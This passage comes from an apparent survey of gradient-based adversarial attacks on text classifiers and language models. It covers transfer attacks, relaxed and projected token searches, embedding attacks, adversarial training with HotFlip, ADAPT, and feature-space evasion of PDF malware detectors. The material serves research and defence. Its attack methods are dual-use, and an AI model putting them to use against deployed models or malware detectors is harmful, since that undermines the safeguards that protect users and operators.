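| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) |

On the Yelp reviews, attacks computed with GPT-2's weights were more effective against BERT than those computed with BERT's own. This is probably because the transfer attack had ten times as many draws and its texts were less similar to the originals (0.83 against 0.92, where 1 means identical). In an image attack, the same result would suggest a masked gradient. The query counts also exclude the work done on GPT-2. A single attack took about 20 seconds, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

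Converting tokens back to text can cause a further problem. An attack may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which form the word "juicy", but the classifier's tokenizer may split that word into "juic" and "y". The classifier then receives an input the attacker never tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They measured accuracy after tokenizing the finished text again, so their figures already account for this effect.

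Other methods are designed to keep the blend close to real text throughout. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) updates the weights directly instead of θ, and after each gradient step projects them back to values that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The projection works much as it does for an L1 budget. It sets the smallest weights to zero, which removes those tokens from the blend, whereas softmax can only bring a weight close to zero. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weights can be spread, which reduces the error from treating a blend as text.

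A simpler approach is to move the embedding freely and replace it with the nearest real token. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) does this before every evaluation, so the loss is always measured on usable text. In the example with three tokens, an embedding at 0.5 becomes the token at 0.4, which works well. But any embedding below 0.2 goes back to the original token, so small steps from there may produce no change. The attacker can also use real tokens in the forward pass and the blend's gradient in the backward pass, which is the idea behind the straight-through estimator.

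These precautions don't always make up for skipping the test on real candidates. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of the Charmer attack. The standard version runs the classifier on a batch of edited sentences and keeps the best. The relaxed version gives each edited sentence a weight and adjusts the weights by projected gradient ascent. It is faster, but it succeeds less often, needs more edits, and strays further from the original meaning.

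Guo and colleagues' method stores a number for every vocabulary token at every position, so a 50-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 needs 1.5 million numbers, usually to change a few words. The method also can only replace tokens, because inserting or deleting one would shift all the later ones, which the weights can't easily represent.

### Attacks that stop at the embedding

An attacker who doesn't need text can use the perturbed embeddings directly, without rounding them to those of real tokens. FGSM and PGD then work as they do on images, with a limit on how far each embedding may move. Ciosek and colleagues' attacks with predicted gradients were mainly of this kind.

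An embedding attack usually produces a list of numbers that matches no sequence of tokens. An attacker can't type it into a website or, as Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge, use it directly against a deployed system. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it in, but that person already controls the model. The attack may also find errors that no real text would cause, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often a text attack would succeed.

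Engineers can still use embedding attacks to train a model, because they are fast. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with training on real altered text. They trained their news classifier in four ways and then attacked each version with HotFlip, allowing only character swaps:

| Training | Errors on unaltered articles | HotFlip success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
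| With adversarial changes to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real swaps gave the best protection and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary articles. The comparison favours this method because the test also used HotFlip, yet the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. To save time during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient and made all the swaps at once, whereas the test used the full beam search. The model therefore faced a stronger attack in testing than in training, like an image classifier trained against FGSM and then attacked with PGD.

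### How much does the gradient help?

The random changes in that table suggest that the gradient finds changes that chance does not. Chan and colleagues tested this more directly on language models. For each swap their attack made, they put a random token at the same position in a second copy of the passage. The attack's swaps raised the loss more than the random ones on all six models, and on GPT-2 they also disturbed the model's internal state more.

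Random swaps alone are damaging. In a separate test on GPT-2, replacing 5% of the tokens at random raised the average loss per token from 3.92 to 4.81, and replacing 30% raised it to 8.57. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The attack tried 50 tokens at each position and kept the one that raised the loss most, whereas the control used a single random token without testing it. Picking the most damaging of 50 random tokens would also beat using a single random one. A fair control would test as many random tokens at each position as the attack does and keep the one with the highest measured loss.

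*P(Yes)* (2026) comes closer to such a control, although it is not about attacks. It uses a language model to score complete answers to forms and puzzles, and searches for the best-scoring answer by changing one or two blanks at a time. It compares changes chosen using the gradient with random changes, and in both cases the model scores the completed answer before the search accepts it. Using the gradient gave better results for some combinations of model and task and worse results for others, and took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. Relaxation did not clearly help either. On a model with 9 billion parameters, it raised the number of perfectly completed forms from 11 to 18 out of 68, while random changes reached 17, though the two searches may have started from different answers.

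The gradient probably helps less in that setting. Each blank has its own list of candidates, and if the list is short, random guesses cover much of it. By contrast, when there are 50,000 tokens to choose from, a random shortlist of 50 contains only a thousandth of the vocabulary, so even a poor prediction from the gradient could be worth computing.

Ciosek and colleagues' results on chat models fit this view. In a shortlist search, they replaced the exact gradient with a linear prediction of it that takes little compute. The success rate stayed about the same, and the number of attempts per second rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. When they had earlier used predicted gradients to move embeddings over ten steps, the attack lost most of its success. A wrong prediction moves the input in the wrong direction in an embedding attack, but in a shortlist search it only adds a weak candidate, which is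 rejected once its real loss is computed. The search therefore needs a roughly correct gradient and gains little from an exact one. Their random control again used untested tokens, so it can't show how rough the gradient could be before it stopped helping.

The starting text also affects the result. Cardoso and colleagues search for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside a language model, much as Erhan and colleagues did with images in 2009. With an ordinary shortlist search, runs from different starting texts often ended with very different losses, which suggests that many had stopped at poor local minima. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search that uses no gradient. Half of the subsequent rounds use the gradient to choose candidate swaps, and the other half use tokens that the language model predicts are likely in that position. Cardoso and colleagues report that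 ADAPT consistently beat the earlier methods they tested, including a search that relied on gradient shortlists alone. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card.

### Whether the altered input still counts

If no pixel changes by more than 8/255, an image almost certainly still shows the same thing. Limiting the number of edits to a text gives no similar assurance, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Guo and colleagues point out. If an edit changes the true label, a model that changes its answer to match has not made an error.

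Spelling mistakes rarely change a text's meaning, since readers can usually recover the intended word. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced the risk further by rejecting any change that produced another word in the vocabulary. When they applied HotFlip to whole words, they needed much stricter rules. A replacement had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and the attack could not change common function words. Under these rules, with one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial inputs in a standard set of film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one odd but convincing example, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review caused an error.

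The contrast between 2% for words and over 90% for characters is partly a result of these rules, and it makes other high success rates for word swaps look doubtful. Guo and colleagues used softer limits. Their altered texts mostly scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity, but a high score doesn't show that the original label still holds. In one example, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. The first statement is that pesticide levels should stay within official limits where these exist. The second was that there is no assigned limit, until the attack changed "no" to "varying". The model then switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is arguably the right answer for the altered pair. In another example, changing "personal computers" to "personal consumers" made the model move the article from science to business, and many human readers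 might do the same. Guo and colleagues did not report a test with human readers like the one Ebrahimi and colleagues ran, so it is unclear how many of their successes are real errors.

With malware, the modified file can look different, but it must still open and run as intended. The attack on PDF files could only add keywords, which protects the file's structure. This rule doesn't cover every dependency, because adding one object may raise several counts at once, while the gradient treats each count as if it could change alone.

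The attacker also has to build a file with the features the search has chosen. This is easy for keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues warn that it can be hard for other features, such as counts of short overlapping byte sequences, where changing one byte alters several sequences and a given set of counts may match no working file. They suggest editing the actual file at every step, choosing the edit that brings its features closest to where the gradient step would have led. Every step then produces a real file, though the search may take a less direct path.
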